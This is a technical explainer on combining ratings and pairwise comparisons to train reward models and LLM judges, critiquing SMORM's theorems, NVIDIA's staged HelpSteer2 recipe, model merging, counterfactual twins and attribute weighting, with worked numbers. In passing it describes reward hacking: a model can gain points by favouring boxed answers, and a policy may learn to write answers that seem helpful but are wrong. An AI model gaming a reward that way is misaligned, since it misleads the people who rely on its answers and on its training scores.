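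The regression loss is less than twice the comparison loss, but its gradient is nearly five times as large. A developer who watches only the two loss curves will underestimate how much the regression loss influences training. The gap widens for bad predictions, because the gradients of the comparison and yes/no losses cannot exceed 1, while an error of 3 points on a rating gives a gradient of 6.

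This matters most at the start of training, when a new head outputs roughly zero for every answer. A comparison then has a gradient of 0.5, and an answer rated 3 has a gradient of 6 for each attribute. For the first few hundred steps, the backbone would mostly be learning that ratings average about 3, which doesn't help with ranking. Subtracting each attribute's mean from its ratings before training, or giving the head a bias term initialized to that mean, avoids this.

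### Label scales and loss weights

Changing the rating scale also changes the balance between the two losses. If the developer divides all ratings by 4, so that they run from 0 to 1, the error in the example shrinks from 0.9 to 0.225, and the gradient on the output from 1.8 to 0.45. Backpropagation multiplies that gradient by the head's weights before it reaches the backbone, and a head that predicts numbers a quarter of the size needs weights a quarter of the size. The gradient reaching the backbone therefore falls by a factor of 16. Stretching the original ratings to a 0-to-100 scale would multiply it by 625. The comparison loss has no equivalent setting because a label such as "A is better" has no units.

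The number of attributes also affects the weight of the ratings. SMORM's formula adds up the squared errors, whereas the standard mean-squared-error functions in machine learning libraries divide that sum by the number of attributes. With five attributes, switching from one to the other changes the weight fivefold.

A developer can correct for all this with a weight β on the attribute loss, and there is a principled starting value. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, squared error becomes the negative logarithm of a probability, apart from a constant, if the labels scatter around their true value in a bell curve and one divides the squared error by twice the variance of that scatter. That gives

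β = 1 / (2 × variance of the label noise)

If repeated ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, β is about 1, the value Zhang and colleagues used. If the standard deviation is 1.4, β is about 0.25. The formula also accounts for rescaling, since dividing the ratings by 4 divides their variance by 16 and multiplies β by 16. Each attribute gets its own weight, which is smaller when its labels are noisier. Ratings do not always follow a bell curve, as the split votes on helpfulness in *Diffusion Reward Models* showed, so the formula gives a first guess that needs checking.

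Checking the weight on the attribute loss can take only a few training runs. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, training on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2, and measured accuracy on RewardBench. At 0.1 and 1, both kinds of head did better than when trained alone. At 0.01, the attribute heads were slightly worse than a model trained only on ratings, and at 10, the overall head was slightly worse than one trained only on comparisons. The usable range seems wide, at least for these two datasets.

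Part of that tolerance probably comes from the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying the attribute loss by ten makes the attribute heads' gradients ten times larger, but AdamW cancels most of that increase. In the backbone, where the two gradients are mixed, β still determines the relative influence of each loss, so it is better to set β by measuring the gradients there. The developer can run a few hundred examples of each kind, record the average gradient that each loss sends to the feature vector, pick a β that makes the two comparable, and also try values ten times larger and smaller. Changing β cannot make the two gradients point in compatible directions if they conflict.

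### A guarantee about attribute scores

Zhang and colleagues also offer two theorems to explain why joint training should work. Theorem 1 connects the overall score to the average attribute score:

mean attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

If this holds with a useful c and a small ε, an answer with a high overall score can't be terrible on the attributes, so a developer could train a policy on the overall head alone. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why SMORM-F and SMORM-M gave similar results in policy training.

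The theorem assumes that feature vectors have a limited length, that the features vary in every direction, and that the attributes are positively associated with preference. The last condition is written in terms of matrices, but a developer can check it by running the attribute heads on both answers of every pair in the comparison data. For each pair, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's scores from the preferred answer's and sums the differences over attributes. The average of these sums must not be negative. In the theorem's setting, c is the average lead of preferred answers in mean attribute score, divided by their average lead in overall score. If those leads are 0.3 and 0.6, c is 0.5.

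The condition is plausible for helpfulness and correctness. It is less safe to assume when the ratings and comparisons cover different kinds of prompts, or when many of the attributes describe style. Zhang and colleagues say that the two datasets need not share a domain. The proof doesn't require a shared domain, but without one we can only guess whether the condition holds until someone measures it. The theorem is also misstated slightly, since it allows the sum to be zero and the proof needs it to be positive. If the sum is zero, c is zero and the inequality no longer connects the two scores.

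A more serious gap is in how the proof handles the comparison loss. It replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss that is smallest when every preferred answer scores exactly 1 point more than the rejected one. The proof relies on the claim that this leaves the direction of the best weights unchanged, which is not true in general. If the preferred answer already leads by 3 points, the Bradley-Terry loss still pushes the scores apart, with a gradient of 0.05, while the squared loss pulls them together with a gradient of 4. The two losses do agree on direction when the feature differences are normally distributed and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but the theorem doesn't assume either condition.

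The slack, ε, is the part of the attribute scores that the overall score doesn't predict, multiplied by the length of the longest possible feature vector and divided by the square root of the smallest variance of the features in any direction. Feature vectors in language models have thousands of dimensions, many of them nearly redundant, so the smallest variance can be tiny. With a maximum length of 10 and a smallest variance of 0.0001, the multiplier is 1,000. Even if the unpredicted part is only 0.1, ε is 100, and a guarantee that the mean rating is at least −98 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4. Zhang and colleagues defend the variance assumption by noting that the feature space has more dimensions than the data's intrinsic rank, but that is a reason to expect variances close to zero.

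Even with a small ε, the theorem would not support all of their conclusions. They argue that if answer A has a higher overall score than answer B, its attribute score has a higher lower bound, so the overall head can guide the attribute heads' preferences. But an answer with a higher lower bound can still have a lower attribute score. Suppose c = 0.5, ε = 1, and the overall scores are 3 for A and 1 for B. The lower bounds are then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Mean attribute scores of 0.6 for A and 1.4 for B would satisfy both bounds.

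The proof contains the bound needed to fix this, which is that the mean attribute score lies within ε of c times the overall score. The two scores are therefore certain to rank a pair of responses in the same order when the overall scores differ by more than 2ε/c. This threshold is 4 points in the example and would be 400 if ε were 100.

Theorem 1 takes the features as given and compares two heads that each fit their own data as well as possible, so it doesn't address joint training or any other way of training the features. The same inequality would hold if one trained the backbone on comparisons, froze it, and then fitted the attribute heads. The theorem is therefore at most an argument for putting both heads on the same features.

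### A guarantee about accuracy

According to Theorem 2, both kinds of head make smaller squared errors when trained together than when trained alone, given enough data. The argument uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameters. An extra label never reduces this information, and more information means less random error in the estimated parameters and therefore more accurate scores. A lemma extends the result to ranking by bounding the average error in a predicted preference probability by a quarter of the square root of twice the mean squared error. For example, a mean squared error of 0.16 allows a probability error of at most about 0.14. The bound holds as long as the errors on the two answers don't tend to have opposite signs.

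The argument is standard and correct, but it covers only random error. Zhang and colleagues set systematic error to zero because they argue that a large enough, well-optimised model is unbiased. This amounts to assuming that one set of backbone parameters is ideal for both comparisons and ratings. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the interference a developer worries about, where training on one label pulls the other head away from its best fit. This can happen if the annotators who compared answers cared about different things from those who rated them, or if the backbone is too small to represent both kinds of judgment well.

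The claim that joint training is strictly better for every answer is also too strong for networks of this size. Twenty thousand answers with five ratings each can add information about at most 100,000 directions in parameter space, and a 2-billion-parameter model has 2 billion. Joint training does not reduce the error in directions where the ratings add no information. The experiments with loss weights are consistent with this, since joint training usually helped but slightly hurt one kind of head at each extreme. I would treat both theorems as descriptions of when joint training might work, and rely on the experiments to judge whether it does.

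### Accuracy on benchmarks

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50. The "alone" columns show a model trained only on comparisons or only on ratings, and the "joint" columns show the same type of head after SMORM training.

| Base model and data | Overall head alone | Overall head, joint | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
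| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Both kinds of head improved in all four settings. The overall head gained more with 40,000 comparisons than with 400,000, which suggests that ratings help most when comparisons are scarce, although the rating datasets also differed. The better read-out depends on the base model. The overall head beat the mean of the attribute heads by 5.6 and 9.2 points with Gemma 2B, but trailed it by 2.1 and 0.9 points with Mistral 7B.

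A plain comparison model is a weak baseline, however. The strongest alternative was usually a version of GRM, which adds a text-generation loss to the comparison loss and needs no ratings. SMORM's overall head scored higher than the best alternative in each setting, by 1.5 and 1.3 points with Gemma 2B and by 1.4 and 0.3 with Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues took the alternatives' scores from the paper that introduced GRM, so small differences in training could explain gaps of this size.

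They also tried Llama 2's margin loss, a simpler way to use the size of a preference, which trains the model to score two answers further apart when one is much better. It raised Gemma 2B's accuracy by about 2 points in both settings but lowered Mistral 7B's by 1.8 and 5.7 points.

Results were similar on other test sets. With 400,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 as training data, joint training raised the Gemma model's accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 73.4% to 83.2%, while GRM reached 79.6%. On MT-Bench, joint training reached 73.4%, the same as GRM and just below the 73.7% of an ensemble of three ordinary reward models.

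The attribute heads also improved on RM-Bench, from 52.0 to 64.4 with Mistral 7B and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs in which both answers have the same style and only one is right. On average, a model trained on ratings alone scored the right answer no higher for correctness than the wrong one, while a jointly trained model scored it 0.43 higher on a normalised scale. The gap in helpfulness scores rose from 0.08 to 0.43. Training on comparisons evidently taught the attribute heads to tell good answers from bad ones. Because the jointly trained model's two gaps are the same, it is unclear whether its correctness head got better at judging correctness or moved towards scoring general quality.

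### Does a 7B model beat a 70B one?

The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM scores 89.0, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA trained on the same ratings. The smaller model's lead comes almost entirely from the chat category, where it is 3.7 points ahead, and it trails on safety and reasoning. It was also trained on 40,000 comparisons that the larger model did not have.

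Joint training doesn't fully explain the 89.0 either. With the same base model and the same two datasets, Zhang and colleagues got 79.9 when they took a plain mean of the attributes. The 89.0 comes from a version with a gating network, trained on the comparisons, that sets the attribute weights for each prompt.

The table with these results also has an error in the row for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. It lists an average of 93.7, but the numbers appear to have shifted by one column. The row's last four entries average 92.0, which matches its first entry and the score Zhang and colleagues give for this model elsewhere in the paper. The 340B model is still ahead of both SMORM models, but by less than the table shows.

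An 8-billion-parameter SMORM trained on 80,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 had a more impressive result. It scored 90.4, the same as ArmoRM, a reward model of equal size whose attribute heads and gating network were trained on about 16 times as much data in total. Good comparisons can apparently make up for having few ratings, though the two models started from different versions of Llama 3.

### Separating the loss from the extra data

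In most of these experiments, joint training adds both an extra loss and extra answers to train on. In the smaller Gemma setting, over half of the overall head's gain came from the safety category, where accuracy rose from 66.2 to 81.1, even though HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute. A wider range of training examples could explain that rise just as well as the rating loss.

Zhang and colleagues ran one set of experiments that comes closer to separating the two. They turned UltraFeedback's ratings into comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the comparisons alone, on the original ratings alone, and on both together. Adding the ratings raised the overall head's RewardBench score from 52.9 to 56.4, and adding the comparisons raised the attribute heads' score from 50.0 to 56.3. The same experiment with HelpSteer2 raised the attribute heads from 51.3 to 56.8. The comparisons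 and ratings came from the same annotations, so the gains are hard to attribute to new information. But these models are barely better than guessing, and combining the labels may do little for a good reward model.

No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. A developer can run the missing control by training three models with the same backbone. The first trains on the comparison dataset alone. The second also trains on the rated answers, converted into comparisons where the higher-rated answer to each prompt is preferred. The third is the joint model, which keeps the ratings as ratings. If the joint model only matches the second, the ranking gain came from the additional answers, and the attribute heads are useful only for fixing the scale or explaining the scores. Zhang and colleagues needed about 16 hours on an H100 GPU to train on 40,000 examples, so all three runs would take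 roughly two days on one chip.

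## Training in stages or merging separate models

A developer can train a model on one kind of label and then the other, or train two separate models and average their weights, instead of training on both losses at once. NVIDIA's matched HelpSteer2-Preference data allow a close test of training in stages.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to predict helpfulness ratings by regression, then kept the same output and trained the model further on comparisons. They made two passes over the ratings but only one over the comparisons, because a second pass led to overfitting. That limit may not apply elsewhere, since Malik and colleagues made two passes over the data when training eight of their 18 best reward models.

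### Three losses for preference strength

Each comparison has a strength m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the three losses that Wang and colleagues tried are

regular: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m × log σ(Δ)

The regular Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for how strongly one answer is preferred over the other. The margin loss, from Llama 2, stays high until the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other's by more than a margin m. The scaled loss, which was new, has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the data three times.

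The table gives each loss for four cases, with the gradient on the score gap in brackets.

| Score gap Δ | Strength m | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.31 (0.27) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

In the third row, the margin loss is 2.13 even though the model has the right order. Its gradient still widens the preferred answer's lead, which doesn't support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that such a high loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. The scaled loss has almost as large a gradient here. The losses differ more at the extremes. When a much better answer already leads by 3 points, the margin loss still has a gradient of 0.50, so part of the update goes to a pair the model already ranks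 correctly. When the model has such a pair badly wrong, the scaled loss has a gradient nearly three times as large as the others.

The scaled loss can also change which answer scores higher. Suppose that for many similar pairs, 60% of annotators call the first answer slightly better and 40% call the second much better. The regular and margin losses both put the first answer about 0.4 points ahead. The scaled loss weighs 60 against 3 × 40 and puts the second answer 0.7 points ahead. Using it therefore makes sense only if one "much better" label should count as much as three "slightly better" labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same formula with strengths of 1, 3 and 10 but calls it a Bradley-Terry loss "with margin", so comparing results across papers requires checking the formula.

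### Ratings first, then comparisons

Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and regression on all five HelpSteer2 attributes scored 92.4. The comparison models scored as follows:

| Loss | Started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Starting comparison training from the regression model raised scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points with all three losses. But only the scaled loss raised the score above the regression model's own 93.0. The margin loss matched it, and the regular loss fell slightly below it.

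A control experiment suggests that the comparisons contributed information and not just more training. Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with comparisons derived from the helpfulness ratings, and the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. They found a larger difference when they trained policies directly on the comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The policy trained on annotators' own comparisons had a win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with GPT-4 as judge, against 32.6% for the policy trained on derived comparisons. This is better evidence for collecting comparisons separately than their earlier remark about disappointing experiments.

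The order of the stages also mattered. A model trained on comparisons first and ratings second scored 92.2, below regression alone. The paper attributes this to a mismatch in scale. The comparison model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so the squared error was very large at the start of the second stage. If that is right, fitting a new output layer before updating the backbone could fix much of the problem, but nobody seems to have tested this.

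The same drift in scores is a problem when ratings come first. The regression model's outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". After the comparison stage and the extrapolation described below, scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. The comparisons improved the ranking, but the scores no longer matched the rating scale. A developer who needs both the better ranking and scores on the original scale can save the regression model and run it alongside the final one, which doubles the compute needed for scoring.

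### Why four more attributes didn't help

The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower on RewardBench than the model trained on helpfulness alone, even though Wang and colleagues chose the weights for combining its five outputs on RewardBench itself, which should have given it an advantage. They searched for the best combination by trying every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The search included a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so the best combination must have scored at least as well as the model's own helpfulness output.

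Poor weighting can't explain that shortfall. Either predicting correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity made the backbone slightly worse at judging helpfulness, or the difference is noise. The five-attribute model was 2.2 points worse on chat but 1.3 points better on hard chat, so the result is at most weak evidence of interference. It is still a reason not to assume that more attributes make a better ranker, though a developer may want the extra outputs to explain a score.

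### Gaps of less than a point

Most of these differences are small relative to the noise in benchmark scores. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, so at 94% accuracy the choice of prompts alone produces a standard error of about 0.4 points, or slightly more because the four categories count equally despite their different sizes. Two models tested on the same prompts share many of their errors, so the gap between their scores is less noisy than it would be if the scores were independent. But training results also vary from run to run, and the published scores don't measure that variation.

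Wang and colleagues' model selection also inflates the scores. For each setting, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. After learning that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with RewardBench prompts, they retrained the best staged model without them, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Whether the overlap or chance caused this drop, a gap of 0.4 points between two recipes means little. Data cleaning had a larger effect than most of the choices between losses. The score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar.

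The final step, which raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1, is the least secure. It uses a method that Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, developed for policies. If training has moved a model's weights in a useful direction, moving them further in that direction may help:

new weights = regression weights + k × (comparison weights − regression weights)

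With k = 1, this returns the comparison model unchanged. The justification is a first-order approximation, under which a small further step improves the model if quality is still rising in that direction. Wang and colleagues tried values of k from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 and found 1.6 best, then searched between 1.51 and 1.69 in steps of 0.01 and settled on 1.52.

They do not name the data they used to choose k. They chose checkpoints and attribute weights on RewardBench, so they may well have chosen k there too, in which case 94.1 is the best of 28 tries on the test set. The search looks noisy, since 1.5 did no better than 1.6 in the coarse search, yet 1.52 scored best in the fine one. Zheng and colleagues chose their factor on separate prompts and warned that extrapolation can amplify spurious features, such as length. Here, most of the gain came from the reasoning category, which rose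 from 96.7 to 98.1. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later pointed out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the right answers to that category's maths prompts put the result in a box and the wrong ones use a different format, so a model can gain points by scoring boxed answers higher.

Work on other models doesn't confirm that the scaled loss is best. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six settings on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench.

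They propose learning the strengths from the data instead of fixing them at 1, 2 and 3. Their loss applies the cut-offs of an ordinal head to the difference between two scores, and training adjusts the cut-offs along with the backbone. With cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a lead of 2 points gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "better" and 20% of "slightly better", with the rest going to ties and preferences for the other answer. The version with the same cut-offs in both directions scored highest of six methods in seven of the 12 tests. It is therefore a reasonable default for developers who have no basis for choosing the strengths, but like the other comparison losses, it doesn't set the absolute level of the scores.

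Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA later trained on the larger HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, which has over 40,000 comparisons. They kept the scaled loss from their earlier recipe but no longer started from a regression model, using an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model instead. They also stopped using RewardBench, which they called "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models.

### Averaging separately trained models

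Merging avoids training on the two kinds of label together at all. A developer trains one copy of a model on ratings and another on comparisons, then averages each parameter:

merged weights = λ × rating weights + (1 − λ) × comparison weights

Merging two models can work when both started from the same model and their weights have not changed much since. Unlike averaging the two models' scores, merging produces one network, which takes no more compute to run than either original.

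*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compares merging with joint training for judges that write their evaluations as text. To rate an answer, the judge reads the prompt, the answer, a reference answer and one criterion, writes feedback, and ends with a number from 1 to 5. To compare two answers, it reads both, writes feedback on their differences, and ends with "A" or "B". The training data had 20,000 prompts with five rated answers each. Kim and colleagues formed all ten pairs of answers for every prompt, used the existing ratings to pick each winner, and had GPT-4 write the feedback comparing each pair.

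In the table, the "ratings" columns show the average correlation with GPT-4's ratings on three benchmarks. The "comparisons" columns show the average percentage agreement with people's choices on three other benchmarks. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B are the starting models.

| Training | Mistral 7B, ratings | Mistral 7B, comparisons | Mixtral 8x7B, ratings | Mixtral 8x7B, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
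| Ratings only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Comparisons only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Joint training made both models worse at rating than training on ratings alone, and barely changed their performance on comparisons. Merging improved both skills. The smaller merged model's average rating correlation of 0.624 probably contains an error, because it includes a correlation of 0.659 on one benchmark where Kim and colleagues elsewhere report 0.617. Using 0.617 lowers the average to 0.610, still far above the jointly trained model's. The smaller merged model's lead in comparisons is less certain, because it is only 0.4 points and the jointly trained model was ahead by 5.4 points on the HHH-Alignment test.

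Kim and colleagues also tested whether merging any two models would help. They merged two judges trained on ratings with different random seeds, then two trained on comparisons, and performance fell slightly in both cases. The gain therefore depends on combining the two formats. They chose among six merging methods using the same benchmarks on which they report results. However, a plain average of the weights scored nearly as well as the best method, so this choice can't explain the lead over joint training.

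### Counterfactual twins

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, found the opposite ranking using comparisons built differently. They wanted small judges that give a yes or no on one criterion, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination. Ordinary rated answers make a criterion hard to learn, because an answer labeled "yes" for one prompt and an answer labeled "no" for another also differ in topic, length, style and much else.

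For each rated answer, they therefore had a language model write another answer to the same prompt that should get the opposite label. A second model compared the two answers in both orders, and they kept the pair only if it picked the expected answer each time. In one example, the prompt asks how to pickpocket someone, the original answer gives instructions, and the new answer refuses. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the original ratings and the new pairs together, with a separate set of added weights for each criterion.

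The judges were tested only on rating single answers. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" classes, where F1 balances precision and recall. The merging results are for the best of three values of λ.

| Criterion | Ratings only | Merged | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| No unsafe content | 88.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
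| No hallucination | 94.9 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Correct tool parameters | 88.8 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correct answer | 94.5 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 87.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Joint training was best on all six criteria, and merging was worse than using ratings alone on four.

### Why curvature matters

Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference with the curvature of the two losses, meaning how steeply each loss rises as a parameter moves away from its best value. They approximate each loss by a quadratic function around the starting model. If w is the share of ratings in the training mix, H the matrix of a loss's curvatures and θ the weights that minimise it, joint training ends at

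θ(joint) = [w H(ratings) + (1 − w) H(comparisons)]⁻¹ × [w H(ratings) θ(ratings) + (1 − w) H(comparisons) θ(comparisons)]

This is an average of the two optima, with each optimum weighted more heavily in the directions where its loss has higher curvature. Merging uses the same λ in every direction. If the two losses have identical curvature, the matrices cancel and joint training gives the same result as merging with λ = w.

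A model with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the rating loss is lowest when both parameters are 0 and the comparison loss is lowest when both are 1. The rating loss has a curvature of 9 for parameter A and 1 for parameter B, and the comparison loss has the reverse. With equal shares of each kind of label:

| | A | B | Extra rating loss | Extra comparison loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
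| Joint | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Joint training leaves each parameter close to the value that minimizes the loss more sensitive to it. Merging moves both parameters halfway between the values that minimize the two losses, and does worse on both losses than joint training.

If the judge only has to rate answers, the best place to be is still the true minimum of the rating loss, where both parameters are 0. Comparisons can only help because a limited set of ratings locates that minimum imprecisely. Zangooei and colleagues therefore set two conditions for useful comparisons:

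- At the weights that minimise the rating loss, the gradient of the comparison loss should be close to zero, so that comparisons do not pull the judge away from what the ratings taught it.
- The comparison loss should be steep in the directions that encode the criterion, so that comparisons correct the judge where ratings leave it uncertain.

Twins should satisfy the gradient condition because a judge that rates both answers correctly will also pick the right one. They should satisfy the steepness condition because the two answers differ mainly in whether they meet the criterion. Zangooei and colleagues infer both points from how they built the pairs and do not measure the gradient or the curvature. In their pickpocketing example, the twins also differ in tone and subject, because one is a refusal and the other is a set of instructions.

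The theory doesn't fully explain why merging won in *Prometheus 2*. Zangooei and colleagues argue that Kim and colleagues collected their comparisons separately, so the two models made unrelated errors that partly cancelled when averaged. But Kim and colleagues built their pairs from the same rated answers and used the ratings to choose the winners, so a judge that rated every answer correctly would also have picked every winner. Cancelling errors can explain why merging beats training on ratings alone, but not why it beats joint training on the pooled data, which by Zangooei and colleagues' own calculation reduces random error just as much as an even merge. The two projects also used different rating scales and models, and one trained a single judge on 1,000 criteria while the other trained a separate judge for each criterion. Any of these differences could matter.

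The experiment with twins also has gaps. Each twin has a known label, so Zangooei and colleagues could have added the twins to the ratings as ordinary rated answers. They did not, so the 2.5-point gain over ratings alone could come from the extra answers and not from comparing them. They trained each judge with one random seed. Merging improved steadily from 81.3 at λ = 0.25 to 86.6 at λ = 0.75, and under their theory the best λ could be higher still, but they tried nothing between 0.75 and 1. For the correctness criterion, the same prompt can appear in the training and test sets with different answers, so a twin written for training may resemble the test answer.

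### Choosing between joint, staged and merged training

Both merging studies used judges that write out their verdicts, so the results may not carry over to reward models with scalar heads. A text judge uses the same output layer to produce numbers for one task and letters for the other. Kim and colleagues found that after one merging method, the judge often wrote a number when it should have picked a letter. Separate scalar heads can't confuse formats, so joint training with them has one fewer possible source of interference.

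A text judge can also read two answers side by side, while a reward model scores each one alone. The merged 7B judge matched people's choices on MT-Bench 70.8% of the time when it compared the two answers and 63.2% when it rated them separately.

No published experiment seems to compare joint, staged and merged training on the same data with scalar heads, so the choice depends on what the scores are for:

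- If the model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, training on ratings and then comparisons is a good first choice. In the NVIDIA experiments, the comparison stage took about a third as much computing time as the rating stage.
- If the scores also need a fixed meaning, joint training with separate heads, as in SMORM, is safer, because the rating loss keeps the attribute scores anchored until the end.
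- If the comparisons come from twins of rated answers, joint training has direct evidence in its favour.

Merging is worth trying in every case because it needs no further training of the backbone. The developer will already have a ratings-only model and a comparisons-only model as baselines, and can average their backbones at several values of λ, including some close to 0 and 1. Each head was fitted to its own backbone's features, so the developer should refit both heads on the merged backbone before testing it. The developer should choose λ, like the checkpoint or extrapolation factor, using a validation set separate from the final test set.

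## Combining attribute scores into one reward

Attribute heads give an answer several scores, but best-of-n sampling and policy training usually need a single number. The developer therefore has to weight the attributes, and the weights can decide which answer wins:

| | Correctness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
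| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.3 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher with the other weights. In general, A scores higher if the weight on correctness is larger than the weight on helpfulness plus three times the weight on verbosity. The verbosity weight is multiplied by three because the answers differ by 3 points on verbosity and by only 1 point on the other attributes. An attribute's influence on the ranking therefore depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary.

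### Weights chosen by hand or on a benchmark

Averaging the attribute scores needs no extra data and suits attributes that are all desirable and about equally important. The averaged score in SMORM, the joint model of Zhang and colleagues, is flawed because it includes verbosity, which is neither desirable nor as important as the other attributes. A developer can give verbosity a zero or negative weight, but it is harder to know whether correctness should count twice or five times as much as helpfulness.

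A grid search like the one NVIDIA's researchers ran on RewardBench covers about 4 million combinations of weights for five attributes and would cover 17 trillion for ten. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to the amount of computation and to the risk of data leakage, since a benchmark used to choose the weights can't then test the model fairly.

If 100 weightings all had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors on RewardBench's 2,985 prompts were independent, the highest-scoring one would beat 90% by about 1.4 points through luck alone. Real weightings share many of their errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but many of the gaps between published reward models are also below 1.4 points. As with merging, choosing the weighting on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

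### Fitting weights to comparisons

Pairwise preferences can also supply the weights. The developer runs the attribute heads on both answers of every pair, writes each answer's scores as a list s, and minimises

loss = −log σ(w · (s(preferred) − s(rejected)))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the only parameters to learn are the weights w, one per attribute.

The fitted weights don't have to add up to 1, and they are larger overall when the attribute scores predict the annotators' choices more reliably. For example, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, answer A leads by 0.2, which predicts that 55% of annotators would prefer it. Weights ten times as large give the same ranking but predict 88%.

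The weights fitted to pairwise comparisons are less trustworthy when attribute scores are correlated. If helpfulness rises by a point whenever correctness does, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 predict the same choices as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so you can't tell from the comparisons which attribute the annotators cared about. Both rewards rank ordinary answers equally well. However, they give different scores to an answer that seems helpful but is wrong, and a policy may learn to write such answers.

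### ArmoRM's weights for each prompt

Fixed weights also stay the same for every prompt, although safety should count for a lot when someone asks about explosives and for little in an algebra problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which sets the weights for each prompt.

"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that an earlier project had trained on comparisons. It removes the model's output layer, freezes the backbone and fits 19 regression outputs to ratings from eight datasets. The attributes include helpfulness, honesty, code readability and a safe-or-unsafe label. It rescales all ratings to run from 0 to 1, and the loss skips any attribute on which an answer has no rating. Similar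 attributes from different datasets keep separate outputs, because people rated one dataset and GPT-4 another.

With a frozen backbone, this stage is ordinary linear regression, and a CPU was enough to run it. Training on the ratings also can't interfere with the features learned from comparisons, because it never changes them. However, an attribute head can only use information already in those features.

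Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each one:

r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ × r(verbosity)

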